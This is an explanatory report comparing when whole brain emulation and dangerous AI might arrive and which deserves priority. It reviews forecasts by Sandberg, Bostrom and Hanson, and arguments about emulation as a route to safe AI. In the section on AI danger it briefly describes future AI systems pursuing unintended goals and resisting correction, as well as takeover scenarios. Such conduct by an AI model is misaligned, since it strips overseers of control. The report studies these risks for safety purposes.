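# Whole brain emulation and nearer-term AI risk: which comes first, and which should take priority

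## What whole brain emulation is, and why its date matters

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a model of a particular brain on a computer. Researchers would record the brain's structure in fine detail, turn that record into software, and run it on a large enough machine. If the copy were good enough, it would behave as the original would have, with the same skills and most of the same memories. Nobody has done this for a human, a mouse or even a worm. The idea was already familiar from science fiction as "uploading" when Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the technical requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Their roadmap, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, still supplies much of the field's vocabulary.

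The date of the first human emulation matters to AI risk because dangerous AI may arrive sooner. Advocates of emulation expect the first human emulation in two to three decades at the earliest, while many AI researchers expect dangerous AI systems within about ten years. This gap might make emulation irrelevant to AI risk, or it might be a reason to speed up emulation or to delay AI until emulation is ready. The argument quickly goes wrong when people use its main terms loosely, so this report defines them first.

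### Emulation, simulation and imitation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run as if it were another. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with simulation. A simulation reproduces the outward results of a system, and an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. They give a formal version. Take a system whose state at time t is x(t), with inputs I and outputs O:

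$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if its internal rule F is also the same as the original's rule f, apart from how the states are labelled. Two programs could therefore give identical answers to every question even though only one of them is an emulation.

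Brains do not meet the strict version. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the outputs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own background noise. The copy would then do something the original might have done. That seems fair, since a person who relived a day would not repeat it exactly either.

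The definition also leaves open how much detail to copy. Few people think an emulation needs every atom. The hope is that detail below some level can be ignored, much as a programmer can ignore the electric currents inside a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and accept that emulation is not feasible if the brain has no such level. Seventeen years later, the right level was still uncertain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, lists proteins, non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits among the features whose importance nobody yet understands well.

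Language models that imitate people differ from emulations. The same survey gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, while an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

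The labels are less settled than the distinction. Schons, a physician who led the 2025 survey, calls language models "widely successful brain simulation models" in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, but writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not brain simulators, because they work on a different architecture, as an aeroplane flies without feathers. The choice of label matters little, because in both texts the models resemble a person only in their outward behaviour.

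Zanichelli and colleagues also set minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation of any kind. The model needs a verified wiring diagram, a realistic variety of cells, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with internal parts, and interacting chemical signals. To count as a "whole brain" emulation, it must include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. Accuracy is measured separately, so a model can meet these requirements and still be inaccurate.

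Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular individual. The first, a generic human emulation, would be a major scientific achievement, but it would be of little use to anyone whose plan depends on copying a specific, trusted person.

Brain-computer interfaces connect a living brain to a machine without copying it. Neuralink's N1 implant, for example, lets paralysed people move a cursor by thought. Its recordings could help people who build brain models, but it has only 1,024 electrodes, while the brain has tens of billions of neurons.

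### Scanning and functionalization

The work has two halves. The first, scanning, means recording the structure of one particular brain, and it currently requires that the brain be dead. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and the connections between them. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the preserved tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve single connections. It can also show which proteins are at a connection, while electron microscopes mostly do not show them.

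Functionalization means working out the rules by which neurons respond and change. Some rules act within milliseconds and determine whether a neuron fires, while others act over hours or weeks as connections form, strengthen or fade. A frozen emulation, which has only the fast rules, might react sensibly for a short while but could not learn or form lasting memories. Researchers work out the rules largely by recording living neurons and disturbing them to see what happens.

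The usual figures for the human brain, 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion connections, are both uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the neuron count to a study of four men's brains, which supports an average from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains, using the same method, suggests between 61 and 73 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion connections for the whole brain. The most precise estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The familiar 170 trillion is therefore close to a count for the neocortex alone and is probably too low for the whole brain. These uncertainties don't change the scale of emulating a human brain. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the human brain is roughly a thousand times larger on any of these counts.

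An emulation needs both a wiring diagram of the brain and equations for how its neurons behave. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, but nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm. The diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one drives another, and many different combinations of strengths are compatible with it. Schons describes a 2024 project with the opposite problem, in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They had equations for the neurons but no wiring diagram, so they extrapolated one from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation had as many neurons as a human brain but did not copy any particular person's.

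The two halves may also finish at very different times. Microscopes can scan preserved tissue slowly, but neural activity has to be recorded in living tissue, and because light scatters in the brain, no foreseeable method can record every neuron at once, even in a mouse. On the other hand, the rules are probably much the same from person to person and may need working out only once, while wiring differs, so every new emulation needs a new scan. A forecast for the first human connectome is therefore not a forecast for the first human emulation, though the two are easily confused.

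### AGI, existential risk and the dates of AI danger

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, though definitions set different bars. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. It proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults with a secondary education on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. One milestone is to beat the median person on all ten, and a much harder one is to reach the 99th percentile on all ten. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", which he describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields that can work alone for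 days or weeks and run as millions of copies. Years could separate the lowest of these bars from the highest, so a claim that AGI will arrive before emulation by a given margin means little unless its author specifies which bar they are using.

Burnell and colleagues test what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A faithful emulation of a capable adult should pass their median test, and would then count as AGI itself. So comparing the two dates only makes sense if AGI means AI that does not copy a particular brain.

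An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a similar definition in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, which separates such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from. He counted a conventional world war and a decade of Nazi-style rule among the recoverable disasters. His definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and does not mention humans. A future with many emulated people and no biological ones might therefore count as survival under his definition but as extinction under the narrower definition above.

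Whether emulation could reduce a danger from AI depends partly on when that danger arrives. Some harm is already happening, including fraud with cloned voices, faked images, and break-ins made easier by AI tools, and emulation can do nothing about it. Catastrophe could come within about ten years, from systems near or past the level of AGI. Such a system might help someone build a weapon, let a small group seize a state, or pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. Amodei describes this period in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Emulation could help here only if it came much sooner than its advocates expect, or if AI developers waited for it. Danger could also come from later systems, which might be far beyond human ability and perhaps designed by other machines. Emulation might exist by then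 and affect the outcome.

### What taking priority can mean

Someone who says that AI risk should take priority over emulation may be talking about money, researchers, government attention, or which technology people should build first, and the right priority could differ for each.

When allocating money, it is more useful to compare what the next grant would achieve in each field than to compare the size of the problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. In a field that small, a modest grant can make a large difference, but a huge one would be hard to spend well. Much of the funding for related neuroscience also could not be redirected to AI safety. The US National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of neuroscience, exists to improve health, so cancelling a mouse-brain project there would not free money for AI safety.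 The two causes do compete for the budgets of philanthropists concerned with existential risk.

Researchers are harder to move between fields than money is. An expert in slicing brain tissue would contribute little to the study of language models. The people who can choose between the two fields are mainly those early in their careers and those who took up emulation because of AI. Schons, who belongs to the second group, says his main motive when he began was to limit the harms of advanced AI.

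Governments can follow only a few unfamiliar technologies at a time. A danger that may arrive within a decade deserves more of their attention than a later one, and ministers and legislators do not yet need to do much about emulation.

The order in which the technologies arrive is a different kind of question from the other three, so two people who seem to disagree about emulation may be answering different questions. One person can believe that emulation should come before AGI and still want nearly all the money to go to AI policy, because slowing AI may do more to secure that order than buying microscopes for brain mapping. Another can think there is no hope of achieving that order and still fund brain mapping for its medical benefits.

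### Danger, remedy or by-product

There is a deeper disagreement about how emulation relates to AI risk at all.

Emulation may be a separate danger from AI, and a later one. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that copyable brains could have immense economic and profound social effects. An employer with an emulation of one excellent worker could run as many copies as the hardware allowed. Partial results might cause trouble earlier by contributing to brain-inspired AI, which uses partial knowledge of how brains work without copying any particular brain. If emulation is a separate danger, it competes with AI for attention, and its later date is a reason to give it lower priority unless preparing for it takes so long that work has to start now.

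Others see emulation as a possible remedy. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align, meaning easier to make act in keeping with human values. One obvious weakness is that a faithful copy of a cruel person would be cruel. The hope also depends on emulation arriving in time, so the date matters more to this argument than to any other. Schons, who started from this hope, now says he is less certain of it because AI is developing so fast.

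Or advanced AI might develop emulation. Amodei pictures powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, and he thinks it could speed up the invention of new laboratory methods tenfold or more. But he also stresses that biological processes in cells and animals take time, and that many experiments can't start until the previous one finishes. Emulation depends on work with both tissue and living neurons, so AGI would probably shorten the wait but not eliminate it. Money spent on emulation today would then be worth only as much as the later delay it prevented.

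These possibilities are compatible. Early AGI might do the laboratory work for emulation while governments held back stronger systems. The emulations might then help make those systems safe, or whoever controlled the emulations might misuse them.

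## The first forecasts for emulation, 2008 to 2016

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what an emulation would need. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft. They thought emulation was in one respect easier to forecast than AI, because it had a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

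### From a level of detail to a date

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it must copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. For most levels, they estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need to run at the speed of a living brain, and the year $1 million would buy that much. They gave two dates for each of these levels, one based on the price trend for ordinary computers and one on the faster trend for supercomputers.

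| Level | What the model keeps track of | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, state of each connection | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
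| 7 | The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

A coarse model can run on a modest computer, but its builders must already understand what each brain region computes. A very fine model requires little knowledge beyond physics and chemistry, but it needs a computer that may never exist. In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

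Level 4 shows how the dates come about. The roadmap's formula for ordinary computers gives the number of millions of operations per second (MFLOPS) that one dollar buys in year t:

$$\text{MFLOPS per dollar} = 2.33 \times 10^{\,0.88(t-2007)/D}$$

D is the time processors took to become ten times faster per dollar, which the historical data put at 5.6 years. The factor 0.88 is there because the kind of arithmetic that simulations use improved a little more slowly. Level 4 needs 10^18 operations per second, or 10^12 MFLOPS, so a budget of $1 million has to buy 10^6 MFLOPS per dollar. Solving for t:

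$$t = 2007 + \frac{5.6}{0.88}\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{10^6}{2.33}\right) \approx 2042.8$$

That is the 2042 date in the table. A budget of $1 billion buys a thousand times as much computing, which brings the date forward by 19 years, to 2023.

The inputs are rough. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10^15 connections, each needing ten operations a thousand times a second. That gives 10^19, ten times the figure in their table, and would move the date to 2049. They weren't worried about errors of this size because they calculated that a tenfold mistake shifts the date by only about five years. Uncertainty about the trend matters more. Their 95% range for D, 3.5 to 8.7 years, spreads the level 4 date from 2029 to 2062. The supercomputer dates also look too early for the stated budget of $1 million. At that budget, the roadmap's formula gives 2026 for level 4 instead of 2019, and it matches the roadmap's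 dates only if the machine costs about $100 million.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. On the trend for ordinary computers, only a billion-dollar project would achieve this before mid-century, and not until 2049.

All of these dates are estimates of when somebody could afford the hardware to run an emulation, assuming that prices keep falling at the old rate. They don't cover when there will be an emulation to run. The roadmap discusses scanning and neuroscience at length but gives no dates for them. Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that the tasks peculiar to emulation, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a neuron's behaviour from its image, were the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and no large industry needed them. Even so, they thought that computing power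 and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold back a successful programme.

Mouse emulation is a test of that judgement. The roadmap estimates that a mouse has a thousandth as many connections as a human, so by the same calculation the hardware for a level 4 mouse emulation would have cost $1 million in about 2023. Nobody has emulated a mouse, so the delay must come mostly from the parts of the problem that the table leaves out.

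### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Six years later Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put the missing parts in. A Monte Carlo model deals with uncertain inputs by drawing a random value for each, working out the result, and repeating this many times. The spread of results then serves as a probability distribution. Each of Sandberg's runs goes through the following steps:

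1. Draw the level of detail that emulation turns out to need, from a bell curve centred near level 5 with a spread of about one level. This fixes the computing power required.
2. Draw the money available for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computing prices, by resampling the historical data and fitting an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. The hardware is ready when the budget first buys the power required.
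4. Draw the year, within the next 30, in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, and the time it takes to succeed (10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10).
5. Draw the time it takes to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, counted from the same starting year, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three strands is finished:

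$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\, T_{\text{scanning}},\, T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Suppose a run draws level 5, a budget of $100 million, and a price curve on which that budget is enough to buy the computer in 2058. Suppose also that work starts in 2025, with scanning taking 12 years and the neuroscience 25. Scanning is then ready in 2037, the neuroscience in 2050 and the computer in 2058, so the run records the latest of these dates, 2058.

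Sandberg made 100,000 such runs. Among those in which emulation arrived at all, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware comes last, society gets some warning, because emulated animals would appear years before the first emulated human. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could follow a long period of apparent failure, and by then computers might be cheap enough to run a great many emulations at once.

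People often meet these results through a review of AI forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, which lists the model at 1% by 2030, 25% by 2050 and 88% by 2100, with a median of 2064. The median is Sandberg's own, but the 25% is slightly high, since his model reaches that level in 2053. In his text, Sandberg gives no figure for 2030, which he calls very unlikely, or for 2100, though he mentions a tail of roughly 10% after this century, close to the 12% implied by Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI explains that it filled some gaps in its table by fitting a curve to the known values.

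More seriously, Epoch AI's table omits the condition "if it ever arrives". In a fifth of Sandberg's runs, computers never become good enough, so at most 80% of all runs can produce an emulation by 2100. Counting the failures, half of all runs succeed by the early 2070s rather than by 2064. Sandberg warned against treating the one-in-five figure as a serious bound on the chance of emulation.

The curve for computing prices affects the median more than any other input Sandberg varied. He reran the model with older price data compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and again with an exponential curve that never levels off.

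| Price curve | 25% by | Median | 75% by | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| S-shaped, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Plain exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The version with the earliest median is also the one in which emulation is least likely to happen at all. With the Nordhaus data, more than half the runs fail, and 2059 is the median of the rest. The exponential version's curve eventually reaches any level of computing power, but it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000, so it reaches the level needed for emulation about fifty years later.

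In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson had objected to an early version of the model. He argued that computing costs would not permanently stop falling, especially while artificial hardware was still far more expensive to run than a brain. He also pointed out that a fixed ceiling on the budget seemed to imply an end to economic growth. Both points are fair, but the exponential results show that removing the floor on costs doesn't by itself bring emulation closer.

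Sandberg did not publish the same exercise for neuroscience, so his paper does not show how much later the median would be with a more pessimistic guess there. The shift could be large, because neuroscience is already the last strand to finish in 51% of the successful runs with the Nordhaus data. He called neuroscience the hardest part to estimate and described the whole model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model usefully makes those guesses explicit, but running it 100,000 times does not make them better informed.

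### Hanson's case that emulation would come first

Neither forecast compared emulation with AI. Hanson, who had taken part in the 2007 workshop, did so in *The Age of Em* (2016). He argued that emulated workers, or "ems", would arrive before human-level AI that people design and write themselves, and from that premise he described an economy run by ems. He likened emulation to porting software. A programmer can move an old program to a new machine by writing an emulator for the old machine's instructions, without changing the program or understanding how it works. Writing a mind from scratch would mean working out everything the brain's "program" does.

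Hanson told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulation needed cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans and a signal-processing model for every type of brain cell. He expected all this within roughly a century. In a blog post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he wrote that his premise would hold even if emulation took several centuries, provided AI took longer.

Hanson's evidence that AI would take longer came from asking people in the field, where he had worked as a researcher from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that his own area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues of similar experience roughly agreed. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. He kept collecting answers until 2017, and AI Impacts, a project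 that studies AI forecasts, counted about 15 in all.

Reviewers of the book saw this as its weak point. Bayesian Investor's review, *The Age of Em* (2016), expresses the most doubt about the assumption that human-level intelligence is too complicated to design. Scott Alexander reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). According to a later Bayesian Investor post, he complained that Hanson had passed over formal surveys of AI researchers in favour of informal ones that suited him better. The formal surveys gave much earlier dates. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy made a similar point about method in its 2016 review of such surveys, describing Hanson's sample as people he "happened to ask".

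Hanson defended his question as the better one, arguing that experts who have watched a subfield for twenty years know how far it has come but have no special knowledge of when all of AI will be finished. He also recalled earlier demonstrations that had looked just as impressive for their time but had led to no sudden burst of progress. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he conceded that he claimed less expertise about how likely his scenario was than about what would follow from it.

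The question was reasonable, but the answers soon stopped supporting a steady extrapolation from twenty years of progress. They ranged from less than 1% of the way to human level, in computer-assisted training, to already past it, in constraint satisfaction. From May 2014, four of the people he asked reported acceleration, which a straight-line extrapolation would miss. One of them, Henry Kautz, said in April 2016 that work on language had sped up noticeably over the previous five years.

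Hanson also judged the two technologies by different standards, AI by its past rate of progress and emulation mainly by what it would require. If he had asked people who model nervous systems the same question he asked about AI, their answer in 2016 would also have been discouraging, because they had not yet emulated even a worm's nervous system.

Some readers accepted that emulations might come first but expected them to build ordinary AI within hours, which would make their head start worthless. Hanson replied by measuring the time to AI in economic doublings. If AI is three centuries away at the present pace, and the world economy doubles every fifteen years, AI is twenty doublings away. If emulations appeared halfway through, ten doublings would remain. An economy of emulations might double every month, so AI would arrive ten months later. But Hanson expected emulations to run so fast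 that they would experience a century or more each month, giving them at least a thousand years of subjective experience before AI overtook them.

He also did not think they could speed this up by putting millions of copies to work on AI. Where economists had measured it, progress rose roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would make about ten times the progress. His whole reply depends on AI research speeding up only as much as the rest of the economy. Anyone who expects fast digital researchers to help AI more than they help farming or construction will forecast a much shorter interval.

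About three years after the book, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that its analysis would prove a useful guide, from at least 5% to 80%. He now argued that no single team was likely to "invent" AGI in one leap, and that if software improved piecemeal, there would still be work for emulations whenever they arrived. This claim is weaker than the original because it no longer requires emulation to come first.

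People could take "emulation first" seriously without accepting Hanson's forecast of centuries, because other forecasts were wide enough that either technology could plausibly arrive first. Sandberg's main result gave emulation a one in four chance by 2053, if it was feasible at all. AI researchers at the time gave dates for human-level AI scattered around the middle of the century and well beyond it. Hanson's later research proposal to Open Philanthropy lists emulation as one of three routes to the first human-level AI, along with a slow accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds. Sandberg thought society might need decades to prepare for emulation, which was a reason to start thinking about it even if it was much less likely than he estimated.

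## How to choose between an earlier danger and a later technology: the arguments of 2010 to 2015

If either technology might come first, people who fear AI can try to influence the order. By early 2010 some of them were arguing online that humanity should speed up work on emulation, because safe AI might be so much harder to build than dangerous AI that nobody would manage it in time. Emulation seemed to avoid this problem, because engineers could copy minds that already had human values instead of working out how to write those values into a machine.

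### Emulation as insurance

Supporters of this idea compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI they believe to be safe, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they emulate a thousand capable people from several professions. Mistakes look easier to survive in the second world. A few of the thousand may be dangerous, but most probably won't be, and the rest can hold them back. The public would also understand the danger of copying a sociopath more easily than that of giving a machine a badly specified goal.

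This argument is weak because the number of emulations would not stay at a thousand. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so a single ruthless emulation could outnumber the other 999 within a day. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though they might also help solve problems that need worldwide coordination. The safety of emulation therefore depends at least as much on who controls the copying as on whom people choose to emulate first.

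Supporters had a better argument about cutting corners. Developers racing to finish an AI can neglect safety and still end up with something that works. Emulation developers might be less tempted to do this, because a copy accurate enough to work at all would have roughly the motives of the original person. Bostrom questioned this in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that preserving someone's values might take more accuracy than producing a useful worker. Brain injuries sometimes change a person's character and leave most of their skills intact, so the worry is reasonable, but nobody can test it until emulations exist.

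Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Shulman, gives the most concrete account of how emulations might help. Salamon asks the audience to imagine an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader has emulations that run a thousand times faster than a living brain, those four years provide 4,000 years of thinking time for work on safety, or 400 years if the emulations run a hundred times faster.

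This needs a lot of spare hardware, and a lead that rivals cannot steal. It also speeds up thinking more than it speeds up experiments. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster does not get a thousand times as much computing power for testing AI systems, so to the emulation every test seems to take a thousand times longer. Salamon counted this as an advantage, because the emulations could keep a closer watch on the programs they test. But it also means the 4,000 years would be worth much more if AI safety turned out to be a mathematical problem than if it depended on long series of experiments.

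Shulman agreed that emulation would probably be the safer technology to have first. He reported that people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought so too, though he warned that further analysis might easily overturn the view. But he did not think this meant that extra money should go to speeding up emulation, since a technology could offer the best chance of survival and still be a poor use of extra effort.

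Some invented numbers make his distinction clearer. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 90% if emulation comes first and 80% if AI does. A large donation to brain scanning that raised the chance of emulation coming first from 2% to 3% would improve the overall chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. If the same money spent on AI safety cut the risk from AI from 20% to 19.8%, it would improve survival by almost 0.2 points, about twice as much, because AI comes first in 98% of cases. AI safety is the better use of the money in this example even though emulation is assumed to carry half the risk of AI. Other participants in the 2010 discussion made a simpler version of the point, that quite a few people were already working towards emulation and very few on making AI safe.

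Shulman gave several reasons why either the earlier danger or the later technology might deserve priority. One was that some preparations need an early start. The theory behind safe AI might be impossible to rush, or the institutions for governing emulations might need decades to gain political influence. He also thought that work on emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation, a point Bostrom later made in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014).

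His most original reason was that the few people who worry unusually far ahead achieve more by working on dangers that give little warning. If people can see a change coming, many of them will eventually prepare for it, including experts who have the right skills but no particular concern for the distant future. Only those few will have prepared for a change that comes with little warning.

The principle does not establish which of the two technologies would give less warning. In Sandberg's later model, emulation gives years of warning if computers are the last requirement met, and perhaps very little if neuroscience is. The principle also concerns only who should work on a danger early, and a danger that gives plenty of warning may still need a great deal of work later.

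Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation itself would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might also be safer, because there would be more emulations at the start. Presumably a larger first group would make it harder for the copies of one person to dominate.

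Eckersley and Sandberg thought much also depended on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owners of computers can protect their processing time from thieves. If processing time is easy to steal, an attacker could run large numbers of copies on other people's machines, and emulation could upset the balance of power between states. Sharing research openly makes emulation safer if computers can be made secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness.

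Their conclusion that sooner is safer compares an early emulation only with a late one, not with AI, so someone could accept it completely and still think AI should get all the money.

### One dangerous transition or two

The most influential objection to the insurance argument, made in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is that emulation would not remove the need to deal with AI. An AI designed from scratch will probably end up more powerful than an emulation because it is not limited by the design of the human brain. If emulation comes first, the world must therefore survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to AI. The world may face only one if AI comes first and that transition goes well, because a safe superintelligent AI can manage whatever comes later, including emulation.

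Let a be the risk of existential catastrophe from AI if AI comes first, e the risk from emulation if emulation comes first, and a′ the risk from the AI that follows emulation. The chances of survival are:

$$S_{\text{AI first}} = 1-a, \qquad S_{\text{emulation first}} = (1-e)(1-a')$$

As a purely illustrative example, suppose developing AI first carries a 20% risk, so the chance of survival is 80%. If developing emulation first carries a 10% risk and the AI that follows carries a 12% risk, the chance of survival is 0.90 × 0.88, or 79.2%. The emulation route is then slightly worse, although each of its two risks is much smaller than 20%. If the later AI carries only a 10% risk, the chance of survival rises to 81% and the emulation route is slightly better.

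The two routes are equal when a′ = 1 − (1 − a)/(1 − e). With the risk from AI first held at 20%, the required improvement depends heavily on how dangerous emulation is:

| Risk from emulation | The later AI's risk must be below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | No value is low enough |

If emulation carries a 10% risk, developing it first lowers the total risk only if having emulations then cuts the risk from AI by almost half. If emulation is as dangerous as AI, developing it first cannot lower the total risk, whatever emulations do later.

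The sums also leave out the added risk from waiting. If emulation comes first only because people hold AI back for 30 years, humanity faces other dangers during those years, such as engineered diseases. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 3% over 30 years, which brings the 81% down to 78.6%. Bostrom thought these background risks were low compared with the risk from AI.

*Superintelligence 27* (2015), Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for her online reading group on the book, includes an objection to this from Kenzi Amodei. Amodei notes that astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may stop civilisations before they spread through space. It is probably not hostile AI, because an AI that took over its planet and colonised the galaxy would be just as visible as its makers. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, dangers other than AI deserve more weight and waiting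 is riskier. But the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence for this, since the obstacle may equally well lie behind us, for example in the origin of life.

The case for emulation first therefore depends on whether emulations would make the later step to AI much safer. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom gave several reasons why they might. Many fast emulations would find a new AI less overwhelming than we would. It is probably easier to control a mind not far beyond one's own. The group that built the first emulations would also have a longer lead over its rivals, and so more time to develop AI without interference.

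But Bostrom had doubts about the supposed advantages of emulation itself. People understand how ordinary humans behave, but they would know much less about modified emulations. Human nature is also not obviously a good model for a powerful being. Emulation might bring slower change than AI, which would give people more time to react, but slower change also makes it more likely that several competing powers emerge, which Bostrom thought was bad. Grace was not convinced that the change would be slower. In her summary, Bostrom concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that it is unclear whether this is still an improvement once the risk of the second is added.

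Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted that there would be two transitions but argued that emulation should come first. He thought the arrival of emulation would be fairly safe, because none of the world's seven billion human-level minds had managed to take it over, and psychologists and psychiatrists have experience in spotting dangerous people. He expected the larger risk to come with AI and thought emulations were the best candidates to handle it. People would want to upload those they considered intelligent and ethical, and those emulations could think faster than any living researcher. They could also give human feedback to an AI that was learning human values, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people could. If such a team could not build a safe AI, he argued, living researchers would be even less likely to succeed.

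The last step assumes that the emulations would work under conditions at least as good as ours, but Eth himself saw why they might not. In Hanson's economy of emulated workers, employers choose whom to copy based on profit and have little reason to favor ethical people. Hanson expected such workers to be smarter and more careful than most people today, and perhaps better at coordinating. But their economy would be much more competitive than ours, so firms might treat AI safety precautions as a luxury.

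Emulation would greatly reduce the later risk only if several things went right. The copies would have to be accurate enough to keep the judgement and values of the people they came from, and their owners would have to keep them secure. They would also have to be affordable in large numbers, which is doubtful if each one costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates. Above all, emulation would have to speed up AI safety work more than AI development. If it sped up both a thousandfold, humanity would face the same danger sooner and be no better prepared. The case for developing emulation first therefore depends on an authority that could make emulated researchers delay AI development. If such an authority existed today, it could make living researchers delay it too.

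Bostrom did not dismiss emulation altogether, and Grace lists the beliefs that would make promoting it more attractive. Promotion makes more sense to someone who doubts that humans will learn to control AI unaided and is not much worried about a second transition or competition among several powers. It also makes more sense to someone who expects the two technologies at about the same time, because otherwise promoting emulation would probably not change which comes first.

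### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

These arguments apply the more general idea of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) defines it as reducing the development of dangerous technologies and accelerating technologies that improve safety, and traces the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Someone who accepts the idea can believe that both technologies will arrive eventually and still try to change which arrives first, because a protective technology, such as a vaccine, is worth much more before the danger arrives than after it.

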